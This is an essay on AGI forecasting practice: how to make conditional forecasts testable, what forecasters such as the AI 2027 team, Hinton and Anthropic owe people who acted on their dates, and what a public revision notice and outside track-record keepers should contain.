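Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they called for an industry-wide pause, which would prevent anyone from testing the forecast. This is no more dishonest than a doctor saying that a patient will die without surgery while hoping that the patient has it.

If companies or governments do slow AI down and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will have neither failed nor succeeded, and neither the forecasters nor their critics should claim the result. But it is hard to decide what counts as a slowdown. One company might halt training for two weeks, or hold back a product while still using it for its own research. A shortage of chips would slow everyone down, but not deliberately. After a miss, the forecasters will be tempted to count such events as slowdowns,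 and the critics will be tempted to dismiss them.

The way to avoid that argument is to write the rules down first. The entries in this table are invented.

| What to record in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| The milestone and who judges it | Superhuman AI Researcher, judged by three named outsiders with access to the companies |
| The deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| What counts as a slowdown | At least two of the three leading companies halve the computing power they use for AI research for three months, by choice or by law |
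| Who decides whether it happened, and when | The same judges, within a month of the cut |
| What happens after a shorter pause | The deadline moves back by the length of the pause |
| The forecast if nobody slows down | One probability, with its meaning stated |
| The forecast whatever anybody does | A second probability, which the judges score in every case |

In the last two rows, "if nobody slows down" can mean two things. Suppose there are 100 possible futures. In 60 of them, AI is on a fast path and a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 unless someone intervenes. In the other 40, progress is too slow for it to arrive that year. Fast progress alarms governments, which prevent the arrival in 30 of the 60 fast futures and never act in the slow ones.

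Suppose the milestone would arrive in 60 of 100 possible futures if everyone left AI alone, but a slowdown prevents it in 30 of those 60. The milestone then arrives in 30 of the 70 futures without a slowdown, or 43%. A forecaster who said 60%, meaning the chance if everyone left AI alone, will look overconfident when judges score only the futures without a slowdown, even though all the forecaster's beliefs were correct. This happens because the slowdowns removed many of the cases in which the milestone would have arrived. Across all 100 futures, the chance of arrival is 30%.

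All three numbers are honest forecasts, but of different things. In August, the *AI 2027* team decided to forecast progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which is the same kind of forecast as the 60%. Such a forecast is the most useful to a government deciding whether to intervene but also the hardest to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

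Some conditions are harder to check than a slowdown. One of the methods in the November post, a simple model by Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. If the year passes without superintelligence, a defender can say the condition must have been false. To make such a forecast testable, its author must also give a probability for the condition or say what people should see in the first few months if it holds.

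Early predictions of that kind remain useful even if a slowdown later cancels the main forecast. The methods in the November post give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, so they should also give different figures for how much AI will be speeding up research by, for example, June 2027. If the forecasters record those figures now and a pause begins in July, judges can still compare them with what happened before the pause. METR's report has already tested the team's August model in a similar way.

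## What do forecasters owe people who acted on an earlier forecast?

When a forecaster changes a date, some people may already have made plans around the old one. Several people have said publicly that they left university, stopped saving for retirement or changed jobs because they expected AGI soon. But most of them seem to have formed that expectation themselves, and there is little evidence that anyone made such a decision because of a single published date.

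### People who say they acted on AGI dates

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. Landymore quotes her explanation in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to go back. Timing mattered to her, since a danger thirty years away would not have kept her from graduating. But Landymore doesn't report whose forecast, if anyone's, she relied on.

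The same article quotes Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the technical forecast behind *AI 2027*. He thought AGI was maybe four years away, and argued that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college means one less year of an already short career. The argument is conditional, but students may reasonably hear it as advice, especially from someone who forecasts AGI.

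Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped paying into his retirement account roughly a decade ago, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. That was about nine years before *AI 2027*, so the scenario can't have caused his decision. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish summary of Business Insider interviews, reports that David Krueger, head of the organisation Evitable, turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry and spends no time planning for a pension.

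Other people with similar fears still save for the future. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a hundred years at 99.9% unless people change course. He saves as much as he can because he does not want to be poor if humanity survives. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, saves more than he used to because he may one day be unable to earn a living from work. He has bought shares in companies that could profit from AI and keeps about half of his investments in broad index funds. If he is wrong about AI, he expects to lose money on the AI shares but to have many working years to earn it back.

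The same expectation can lead one person to stop saving and another to save more. A forecaster can know that some readers will act on a date, but not what they will do.

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left AI work in September 2026. He thought people might lose control of the technology by the end of 2027, according to Пятый канал's *Чего ждать к концу 2027 года*, a Russian report based on The Wall Street Journal. He also objected to the race between companies, and he had heard colleagues at Anthropic discuss how close the critical point was, so he had more to go on than a forecast on a website.

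One person does name *AI 2027*. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike describes reading the scenario in May, then reading books on AI safety, taking a course and studying research papers. He gave the scenario several months of attention and seems glad he did.

Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, which makes him its best-known reader among officials. That doesn't show that he planned around it. Marcus blamed the forecast for national policy, but he names no decision that would have gone differently if the title had given another year. Anthropic more clearly asked officials to rely on its date, because it put the date in policy recommendations to the White House.

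Even very blunt advice may move few people. Elon Musk said that saving money was pointless in an interview in which, according to Gizmodo, he also predicted AGI in 2026. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement* recounts that Business Insider then asked its newsletter readers whether they would stop saving, and roughly 94% of the 200 or so who replied said they would carry on. Those readers chose to answer, and business newsletter subscribers are probably keener savers than most people.

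### Hinton's advice about radiologists

An older forecast gives better evidence because researchers asked the people it might have affected. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

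A student had good reason to take Hinton's forecast seriously. According to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic, training after college consists of four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of residency and one or two years of further specialisation. Someone who started medical school in 2016 would have finished in 2026 or 2027, just after the latest date Hinton gave.

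The number of active radiologists in the United States instead rose by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, who says there is still a "huge shortage" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Reading scans is only part of the job, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor gives the final reading. AI tools also made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which raised demand for them.

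Four surveys asked medical students how AI affected their interest in radiology.

| Students surveyed | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,184 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland | 33% marked AI as a reason medical students avoid radiology |
| Students at 32 US medical schools | One-sixth of those who would have put radiology first didn't, because of AI |
| 101 in São Paulo | Of 26 who had considered radiology, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI |
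| 281 in another survey | 9.6% would change their choice of specialty because of AI, and 33.8% might |

The largest survey, *Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025), is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It asked students what they believed puts medical students off radiology, rather than what had put them off personally. Only 1.7% of the students at the participating universities replied, and 62% of those chose lack of patient contact, nearly twice as many as chose AI. The American result reported in Becker's Hospital Review comes closer to measuring changed plans. So does the São Paulo result in *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, but it rests on eleven people. The fourth survey, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, asked a hypothetical question. The results in the table concern AI in general,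 so none of them isolates Hinton's influence.

Students' actions were less dramatic than what they told researchers. According to *Diversity in radiology*, which gives figures for 2017 to 2021, the number of applicants to American training programmes in diagnostic radiology fell to 2,274 in 2019 and rose to 2,577 in 2021, the highest of the five years. In December 2024, RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* described record interest among medical students. The company Marit Health blames Hinton for scaring students away, but by its own figures the share of American medical students applying had already reached a 25-year low in 2015, a year before he spoke. Nobody can observe whether applications would have risen faster without his advice.

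Some people probably did change their plans. The resident in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. This is second-hand, but it's consistent with the steady totals. The number of funded training places limits how many radiologists the United States produces, so when one student withdraws, another can take the place. The totals therefore don't show the harm to the student who withdrew.

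Hospitals didn't follow Hinton's advice. American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to a passage that Inside Story quotes. The Decoder argues that patients could have suffered severely if medicine had followed the advice, which is a fair criticism of it.

Hinton changed his position in stages. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025, he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he added that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

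He deserves credit for saying so to a large newspaper. But the narrower claim doesn't support the original advice, since a hospital still needs radiologists if AI can do only one of their tasks. His explanation is therefore a correction, and it could have come years earlier, when doctors first pointed out what else radiologists do. The delay matters to people choosing a career, because a student who gave up radiology in 2016 would have been well into another profession by 2025.

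People who pass on a forecast can check their own part in spreading it. The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's argument in person in 2016 and found it compelling. When he read years later that radiology was doing well, he checked whether his own book had simply repeated the claim. He found that the book had instead named five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term.

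### Why a change of mind creates an obligation

Forecasters may take on an obligation to people by telling them something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argued that a speaker who tells someone something gives an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly treated telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If they are right, listeners can rely on the speaker instead of examining all the evidence themselves. Most readers of *AI 2027* had to rely on it in this way because they couldn't have checked the simulation code.

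A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 assures readers only that 40% is an honest and careful estimate. If 2027 ends without AGI, that wouldn't break the assurance. But if the forecaster privately drops to 10% and leaves the 40% on a website, new readers will trust a number the forecaster no longer believes.

Laura Caponetto's *Undoing Things with Words* (2020) distinguishes retraction, which cancels the rights and obligations that a statement created, from amendment, which makes the statement stronger or weaker. A forecaster who openly moves from "likely" to "possible" is amending the forecast. Either way, the people who relied on the statement need to find out, just as dinner guests need to know if the host cancels.

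Two principles from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promises in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) help explain why some forecasters owe more than others. The principle of *due care* requires people to avoid leading others into reasonable but false expectations when they have good reason to think that relying on those expectations will cause the others significant loss. The principle of *loss prevention* requires anyone who has created such an expectation, deliberately or through carelessness, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning can be enough.

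Scanlon was writing about expectations of what the speaker will do, but extending his principles to forecasts seems natural, because the listener's loss is just as real when the false expectation is about AI. The main difference is that someone who said she would come can prevent the loss by coming, while Kokotajlo can't make AGI arrive on schedule and can only warn people.

Promptly correcting a forecast can prevent most of the loss to someone who acted on it. Suppose someone thirty years from retirement stops saving $10,000 a year because of a forecast, and savings grow by 5% a year after inflation. If they resume after ten years, their retirement fund will be about $334,000 smaller. If a correction leads them to resume after two years, the shortfall will be about $80,000, which is about three-quarters less. These figures overstate the harm because the person could spend the money they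 didn't save.

The obligation should grow with the loss a forecaster can foresee and with how hard the forecaster tried to be believed. A researcher who mentions a probability in a comment thread has done little to encourage people to rely on it, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues put a year in their forecast's title and gave interviews to large audiences. The New York Times ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, with the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The newspaper chose those words, but once they were published, Kokotajlo had good reason to expect that many people would take the year literally.

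A forecaster who gives advice takes on a heavier obligation than one who only gives a date, because advice tells people what to do. Hinton told medical schools to stop training people. More recently, Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, similarly warned in Financial Express' *Law and Med school are no longer safe* that students who take law or medical degrees may be "throwing away" years of their lives because AI is developing so quickly. If Tarifi changes his mind, he will owe prospective doctors more than a forecaster who had only published a median date would.

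The obligation is strongest towards people the forecaster advised in person. A forecaster who told a particular student to leave university knows that student's name and can write to them.

### Correcting and updating in securities law

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in cases where companies told investors something that later turned out to be wrong. Their rulings don't bind AGI forecasters, but the courts distinguish between two situations that are easy to confuse.

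In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a case about an engine maker's warranty costs, a federal appeals court in Chicago distinguished a duty to correct from a duty to update. If a company makes a statement of fact that it believes, and later learns that the statement was false when made, it must correct it. The court refused to recognise a duty to update a projection when later events make it untrue, which some lawyers had argued for. It reasoned that a projection that was reasonable when made doesn't become a fraud because things turned out differently.

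An appeals court in Boston had been more open to a duty to update in *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990). Investors had sued over Polaroid's statements about its failing instant home-movie system. The court ruled for Polaroid, but it accepted that in special circumstances a company may have to say more about a statement that was accurate when made. This could happen if the statement had clear implications for the future that people could be expected to rely on, and the facts then changed.

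Fixing the bug in the *AI 2027* model was a correction, because the bug made the published result wrong from the first day. Both courts would recognise that kind of error. By July 2025 Lifland had moved his median for AGI, partly because of corrections to the model, but the scenario's foreword didn't include a note about dates until 22 November. He should have told readers of the scenario sooner.

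Kokotajlo's move to earlier dates in April 2026 was mostly an update. By the reasoning in *Stransky*, he could have said nothing, because his January forecast still accurately recorded what he thought then. That reasoning works for a dated document in an archive, but less well for a website that keeps attracting readers, many of whom will assume its authors still believe what it says. A forecaster who promotes an old page, or leaves it up unmarked, in effect repeats the claim.

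A forecaster who promises updates also takes on a stronger duty to provide them. When AI Futures Project said it hoped to publish an update every quarter, it gave readers a reason to assume that silence meant its forecast hadn't changed. Someone who publishes a single forecast and says clearly that they won't update it owes readers much less.

The comparison with securities law fits companies better than independent forecasters. Securities law protects investors, who know less about a business than its managers do. Most AGI forecasters sell nothing and work largely from public evidence. Anthropic's position is much closer to the one the law covers, since it has private data about its own progress and was preparing to sell shares when METR published its report. If Anthropic no longer believes its date for powerful AI, it has less excuse than an independent forecaster for not saying so.

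A revised forecast is worth announcing when the change is large enough to alter someone's decision. This resembles the test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event matters to investors depends on both its probability and its size. Fixing the *AI 2027* team's time-horizon model lowered its estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Whether that drop should change a student's decision to leave university depends on how much the student would gain by leaving if the coder arrives by then and lose by leaving if it doesn't.

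| Student | Gain if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Leaves if the chance is above | At 55% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 20% | Leaves | Leaves |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 40% | Leaves | Stays |
| Cara | 1 | 3 | 75% | Stays | Stays |

The threshold in each row is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Only Ben's decision depends on the correction. The forecaster doesn't know which readers are like Ben, so the only way to reach them is to tell everyone. A change from 55% to 53% would affect hardly anybody, so it can wait for the next regular update.

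### Objections to the duty

Forecasters often answer complaints by pointing out that they hedged. *AI 2027* had caveats in a footnote and in its launch post, and a reader who ignored both bears some responsibility for what followed. Scanlon's principle covers only reasonable expectations, and it wasn't reasonable to treat the most likely year as a certainty. But readers can't learn from a hedge in the original forecast that the forecaster has since changed the estimate.

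Once a forecaster learns that many readers have missed the hedge, the misreading is foreseeable, and leaving it uncorrected is a choice. A related US law has since 1995 protected many company projections from private lawsuits if they come with "meaningful" cautionary statements, and courts have refused to accept boilerplate. A warning may be meaningful in content, but it does little to prevent losses if most of the audience never sees it.

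A second objection is that adults are entitled to take their own risks. Blair made a decision about her own life and found work she had reason to value. Nobody owes her compensation for an honest forecast, and it would be condescending for a forecaster to talk readers out of choices they have thought through. But people need current information to weigh a risk properly, so respect for their choices is a reason to tell them about a revision. American rules for clinical trials similarly provide for telling participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue, even though the participants are adults who agreed to the risks. The objection is even weaker when the reader is an official, who is taking risks on other people's behalf.

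The most serious worry is that a heavy duty would punish forecasters for being specific. Kokotajlo and Lifland published numbers that others could check and have spent much of the time since explaining changes to them, while someone who says only that AGI is coming "soon" never has to issue a correction. If forecasters faced lawsuits or disgrace for each revision, many would make vaguer forecasts, and readers would know less. Congress had the same concern about companies when it created the 1995 protection, and the law explicitly creates no duty to update a projection.

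This is a good argument against penalties and for keeping the duty easy to fulfil, but a poor one for exempting vague forecasters. The duty depends on what the audience took from the forecast and might do because of it. A speaker who has told students for years that long degrees are pointless because AGI is near has encouraged them to rely on a forecast, even without naming a date. If that speaker now expects AGI in the 2040s, the students need to hear about the change just as much as if the original forecast had been a precise median. Enforcing this is hard because critics must first establish what the speaker meant, but interviewers can at least ask the speaker.

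Posting a public notice and marking the page with the old forecast would take an explicit forecaster a few hours. A rule that requires this shouldn't also require anyone to track down each reader or answer for how every newspaper reported the forecast. Some forecasters will still prefer to be vague, and the best remedy is probably for readers to give more credit to those who revise openly.

Warning people early can be right even if the date proves wrong, because a moderate chance of AGI is reason enough to prepare. Kokotajlo defends his team's proposal to slow AI down on similar grounds, telling Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

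That can justify giving the warning, but not leaving an old date in place once the forecaster has stopped believing it. Some forecasters may fear that announcing a later date will make the public complacent. If they keep quiet for that reason, they are using readers' mistaken beliefs to get the behaviour they want, and this harms the readers who gave up a degree or a salary. Forecasters can say that they now expect a later date and that the danger still deserves urgent work, and let people decide whether they agree.

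### People who relied on a later date

Forecasts that put AGI too late can also mislead people who act on them, though complaints about reliance usually concern people who expected it too soon. Someone who read in January 2026 that superintelligence would arrive in 2034 might have turned down a job in AI safety and begun a five-year doctorate. By 10 November, the *AI 2027* team thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If the team is right, that person would still be a student when the safety work matters most.

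She has as strong a claim on the forecasters as someone who left university because of the original scenario, but it is harder to work out who owes her what. The newspapers that presented the 2034 date as Kokotajlo's opinion should correct that attribution. But Lifland's own median for AGI at the time was January 2035, so the team did give her a reason to expect a long wait, and it owes it to her to say that its members no longer expect one.

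The team published the earlier dates in April, August and November, but a reader who had learned of the delay from a national newspaper was unlikely to see a routine update on the team's own site. The team had rebutted five outlets by name in January, and it could have made a similar effort in April to tell them that the dates had moved closer again.

Someone who left a degree because a forecast was too early may be able to return to it, though often with less money and a few years older. Someone who delayed preparing for AGI because a forecast was too late can't get that time back if it arrives. But which error is worse depends on the person, so this difference doesn't justify announcing earlier dates more loudly than later ones. A safety researcher may lose most from a date that is too late, whereas a medical student with large debts may lose most from one that is too early, and forecasters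 have both kinds of reader. Forecasters are also poorly placed to judge which error is worse for strangers, particularly when they want the public to support a pause.

Some people will act on the November forecast. If better data show that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.3 rather than the team's estimate of 1.7, anyone who left university in November because of the forecast will need to know while they can still re-enrol.

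## What should a public revision contain?

AGI forecasters have no shared rules for announcing a changed view, but climate scientists, journal editors and fact-checkers do. Those rules deal with mistakes, so they cover only part of what a forecaster needs, but they settle some practical questions, such as who decides that a claim was wrong and where the notice goes.

### Rules in other fields

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrongly reported that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. After an outside review, the IPCC (2011) adopted a protocol for handling errors. The protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to add later research or to argue for a different interpretation.

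The current leaders of the relevant IPCC working group consult the chapter's authors and decide whether to act on a reported error. If the authors accept the error, they usually draft the erratum themselves. If they don't, a small review group examines the dispute, and a committee of at least three outside experts then does so if necessary. The time limits for these steps add up to eight months, and the *AI 2027* team could change its dates three times in that period. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum" describing the claimed error and stating that the dispute is unresolved.

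Before posting any erratum, the leaders also check whether the error affects the report's summary for policymakers. The panel may post a short explanation with the erratum (IPCC, 2024), so readers won't always learn how the error happened.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, says in its *Retraction guidelines* (2020) that they should consider retracting an article if there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether because of honest error or fraud. Plagiarism and several other serious faults are also grounds for retraction. If the main findings still hold, a correction is usually enough. JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* explains that the editor makes the decision and can retract an article even if its authors disagree. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* reports that COPE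 has since revised its advice and added guidance on expressions of concern. These warn readers about an article while doubts about it remain unresolved.

The International Fact-Checking Network sets standards for fact-checking organisations. Under its code, set out in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, each member must publish a corrections policy that explains how it handles major mistakes, especially those that change a verdict. Members judge their own mistakes, but readers who think a member is breaking the code can complain to the network.

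| | What triggers a notice | Who decides | Where it appears | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | An avoidable error of fact or accuracy | The working group's current leaders, with the authors | The websites of the IPCC and the working group | A separate erratum corrects it |
| COPE | Clear evidence of unreliable findings, or another serious fault | The journal's editor | A free notice, with a link from every online version if possible | It normally stays online, marked as retracted |
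| IFCN | Credible evidence of a mistake worth correcting | The fact-checking organisation | Where users of the original are likely to see it | The organisation publishes a corrected version |

None of these rules requires a notice when new evidence makes a claim that was reasonable at the time out of date. The IPCC can leave such changes to its next assessment. A scenario on a website has no next edition, so its readers need to be told about changes prompted by new evidence as well as mistakes.

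### A standard for AGI forecasts

A forecaster could borrow from all three sets of rules, add one for updates, and give each revision seven things:

1. the old and new figures for the same milestone and the same statistic
2. the reason, marked as new evidence or as a mistake
3. a notice on the page that carried the original forecast
4. publicity in proportion to what the original forecast received
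5. past forecasts that stay visible, with their dates
6. the date of the next review
7. what the change does and doesn't mean for someone deciding about study, savings or work

All of this fits in a short notice. Here is an invented one:

> *Revised 1 March 2027.* We now give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, down from 55%. Our median has moved from mid-2030 to 2032. About a third of the change comes from new test results, and the rest comes from fixing an error in our model. All our earlier forecasts are below. We will review this one on 1 June. A 40% chance is still worth planning for, but if you left a course or stopped saving because of our old figure, you may want to reconsider that decision.

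Giving comparable old and new figures would have prevented the main confusion of January 2026, when newspapers compared an old mode with a new median. It also helps to give the old and new probabilities for the same date. The November post by Lifland and colleagues opens by contrasting Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, with the new view that one will likely arrive in 2027. The deadlines differ, so a reader can't tell from these figures how much his probability for 2027 rose.

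The reason for a revision matters because a mistake should lower readers' trust in the forecaster's method, while new evidence mainly changes what they know about AI. Many revisions involve both, and a forecaster can separate their effects by running the old and new methods on both the old and new data, as in this invented example.

| Median date for AGI | Last year's data | This year's data |
|---|---|---|
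| Old method | 2028 | 2029 |
| New method | 2030 | 2032 |

A forecast might move by four years when the forecaster both adds new data and changes the method. If the forecaster adds the data first, the data account for one year and the method for three. If the forecaster changes the method first, each accounts for two years. Neither split is more correct, so an honest notice would give all four dates, one for each combination of old or new data with the old or new method.

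When a forecaster and a critic can't agree on whether there was a mistake, the IPCC's contested erratum is a good model. For example, Lifland and titotal disagreed for months about whether the growth curve in the *AI 2027* model was reasonable. A few lines on the forecast's page could have given both positions.

The notice belongs on the original page because old links still lead there. After correcting a technical supplement, a forecaster should also check whether the front page, main graph and title still give the right impression, much as the IPCC checks its summaries. Lifland's coding error was in a supplement, but far more people read the scenario. COPE advises linking notices from every online version, which for *AI 2027* would include the PDF, audio recording and video. Someone reading a PDF they saved in April 2025 won't see a note on the web page.

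Publicity is the hardest of the seven to get right. The IFCN asks its members to try "as far as possible" to reach people who used the original, a demanding standard even though it doesn't require them to succeed. A forecaster who gave a date in a newspaper interview can write to the journalist when it changes, and one who gave it on a podcast can ask the host to add a line to the episode notes. Forecasters should make the same effort whether the date moves earlier or later.

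Keeping old forecasts visible lets readers judge the forecaster's record and check that the "old figure" in a notice is correct. Without a fixed review date, forecasters can wait to speak until the news suits them, and readers can't tell whether silence means the forecast is unchanged. If a review changes nothing, the forecaster can say so in one sentence.

People making plans usually need to know the chance that AGI arrives before a particular date, such as graduation. A student starting a four-year degree in autumn 2027 needs the forecaster's probability of AGI by mid-2031, which may change a lot or very little when the median moves by a year. Forecasters should also make clear that any expertise they have is in AI, not in whether the degree is worth its cost.

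### Two forecasts against the standard

The table applies the standard to the *AI 2027* team and to Dario Amodei's date for "powerful AI", which Anthropic adopted in its recommendations to the White House.

| What a revision needs | *AI 2027* team | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable figures | A full table in January 2026, nine months after the launch and after the misleading headlines | A range of dates, with no probability and no newer figure |
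| A labelled reason | Usually: mostly better modelling in December 2025, four numbered reasons in April 2026 | No announced change, and no known explanation for keeping the date while others moved theirs |
| A notice on the original page | Since November 2025, though its link went out of date | None known |
| Proportionate publicity | A rebuttal of five outlets in January, but mainly blog posts for the earlier dates | A co-founder confirmed the date six months later |
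| Visible past forecasts | Yes, back to 2018 | No known list from the company |
| A next review | Roughly every quarter | None known |
| Meaning for personal decisions | General advice to prepare for AGI soon | None known; the recommendations were for officials |

The team does well on most of these. Its website has separate pages for Kokotajlo's January and August 2026 forecasts, so anyone can compare them. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result, which lets a sceptic regrade the scenario with different weights.

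The notice on the original page is weaker. It appears in brackets after six other paragraphs in the foreword by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Kokotajlo replaced the January 2026 figures in April, but the notice's link to the "latest forecasts" still led to them after the site's menu had added a link to *AI 2040*, published that July. Linking to a page that always shows the current forecast would solve this. The AI Futures Project handled its January history better by adding a note at the top that directs readers to the April update.

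The team's schedule slipped too, with the update after April's coming 136 days later, about six weeks late for a quarterly series. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the delay to work for *AI 2040*, a post about regulation and changes to the model. That explanation is useful, but it came with the late update, and a line in early July giving a new date would have helped people who were waiting.

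The comparison is harder on Anthropic than it looks, because the company hasn't announced a new date, and a forecaster who hasn't changed a forecast doesn't owe anyone a revision. Forecasting is also the *AI 2027* team's main work, while Anthropic mostly builds AI. But Anthropic asked a government to plan around its date, and the end of the range is only months away. It could fill several of the gaps by publishing one dated sentence, "we still expect this", with a probability. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, it will need to publish a full notice.

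### Should *AI 2027* have a different title?

The title is the hardest part of the *AI 2027* record to judge. Anyone who shares the scenario repeats a year that, for much of 2025 and 2026, was earlier than any of the team's main medians for AGI. Link previews make this worse, because many people who see them will never open the page. The site gives social networks the title "AI 2027" and the description "A research-backed AI scenario forecast", with no publication date or caveat.

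But a new title would obscure what the team originally claimed. Critics would reasonably suspect the team of trying to hide a bad forecast, and people looking for the scenario that Vance read might not realise they had found it. The new date might not last either. If the team had changed the title to "AI 2030" in January 2026, it would have had a reason to change it back in November.

It is better to keep the title and put a line directly beneath it, such as "A scenario published in April 2025. See our current forecast." The team should add the same words to the link preview. Journals do something similar when they keep a retracted article's title and mark it as retracted. The line is still worth adding even though the team expects 2027 again, because the claim behind the year has changed.

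### Outside record-keepers

Forecasters can leave embarrassing predictions out of their own histories, so records kept by other people are valuable. But these records vary a lot in quality.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed 11 predictions, five of them settled. It counted one as a hit, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counted the other four as misses, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

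Much of AI Forecast Ledger's method is good. Each entry has a grading rule, links to archived evidence and a dated history of the verdict. The site keeps news separate from graded evidence on a page called *The Wire* (2026). Each item there includes a quotation, and some items link to the predictions they bear on. But it isn't clear who runs the site, so readers can't check for conflicts of interest.

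Its entry on Hinton and the radiologists shows how grading can go wrong. Hinton predicted that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger's rule instead tests whether AI had displaced them by about 2021, which is a different claim. The entry has a chart for the number of radiologists compared with 2016, but its only "measured" point is a projection of 25.7% growth between 2023 and 2055. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdict of "Missed" and agreed with it. That verdict is probably right anyway, but most of the evidence on the page doesn't test what Hinton said.

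The one hit has a similar problem. The ledger credits it to Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Christiano, but winning the bet doesn't show that he thought the result was likely.

The front-page entry on Hinton also doesn't mention that he later admitted getting the timing wrong. If a ledger records only the first claim and the outcome, readers can't distinguish someone who openly revised a forecast from someone who ignored the evidence until the deadline. It would be fairer to list each revision and grade each forecast separately, so that the original miss stays on the record and the revision gets credit if it was more accurate.

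How record-keepers choose predictions matters as much as how they grade them. The predictions that get the most attention are often the most extreme, so getting one of five right is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, someone building a tool to score forecasters asked for names. One reader wanted a roughly random selection instead, because they could have suggested Gary Marcus, but only because they disagreed with him and expected him to look bad.

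Hit rates can also favor vague forecasters. AI Prophecy Index (2025) marks a prediction right or wrong only if the public record is specific enough, and leaves the rest out of its hit rate. Suppose one forecaster makes ten clear predictions and gets six right, while another makes ten predictions, only two of them clear, and gets those two right. The first scores 60% and the second 100%. A good record would also show how many of each person's predictions were too vague to score.

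Some publishers grade their own forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% under a more lenient rule that gives partial hits half a point. Neither rate measures how good the forecasts were, because someone who makes bold predictions and gives each a 50% chance should expect to miss half of them.

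World Monitor, which publishes and scores geopolitical forecasts, tells software developers not to rely on its track record while that record is being audited. This warning works like a journal's expression of concern, and more record-keepers should be willing to issue one. But World Monitor's scorecard covers only a moving window of recent forecasts, so old results eventually drop out.

Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems because they fix the question in advance and store each answer with its date. The AI Futures Project used Metaculus entries to reconstruct what Kokotajlo believed in 2018, which he might otherwise have been unable to show. Platforms also publish reviews of their own records, though the review of AI questions by Metaculus (2023) predates every forecast in the *AI 2027* dispute.

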